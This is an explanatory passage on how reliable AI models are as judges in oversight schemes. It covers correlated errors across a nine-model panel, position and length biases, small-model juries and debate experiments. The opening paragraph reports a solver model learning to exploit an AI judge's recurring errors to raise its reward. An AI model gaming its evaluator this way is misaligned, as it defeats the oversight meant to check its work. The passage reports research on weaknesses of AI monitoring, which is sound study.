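AI judges don't tire as people do, because software can start every verdict from the same state, but this doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge gave eight separate verdicts on each answer, and the solver's reward was their average. Averaging made the reward less noisy, but without a critic the solver still learned to exploit the judge's recurring errors.

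Using different AI models as judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions. In two of the sets, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

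On the first set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the other two sets, the best single model beat the panel.

Kohli measured how much correlated errors weakened a panel of nine AI judges, using the same survey formula that gives the design effect for clustered raters. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step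 made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, based on ten people per question. This is probably too high, because the study counted the majority's answer as correct and so missed any mistake that most people shared. The AI panel consisted of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

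AI judges also have biases about format. When Kohli had the nine models compare 1,000 pairs of AI answers, all of them leaned towards the answer listed first, despite instructions not to. The AI judge that Kenton and colleagues used favoured longer criticisms. A developer who replaces tired people with AI judges therefore still needs to set word limits and balance the order in which answers appear.

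*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, while the best single model scored 89.55% with a third of the computation. When the models discussed their verdicts, no group did better than its strongest member alone.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models judged debates. Besides the gain for GPT-5.2 and the large loss for Gemma-3-4B, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though either of these last two changes could be due to chance. All five commercial models still finished well above the 57.6% that people reached, probably because the models had already learned many of the facts.

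That advantage would disappear on questions whose answers no judge knows. Carro and colleagues imitated mistaken judges by instructing AI models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% under this instruction, but raised the accuracy of people who really held a false general belief from 20.0% to 44.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the instruction told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its view if the debate gave it strong reasons. The model may have been playing its role instead of misjudging the arguments.

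Discussion among copies of the same model favoured the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

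AI judges can still be the better choice for some tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges with human-like personas assessed factual claims more accurately than people did. A panel of people and AI models could do better still if the two groups make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, and the people's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance. But the researchers told each model to defend one of the two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a panel would be if people and AI judges voted independently.
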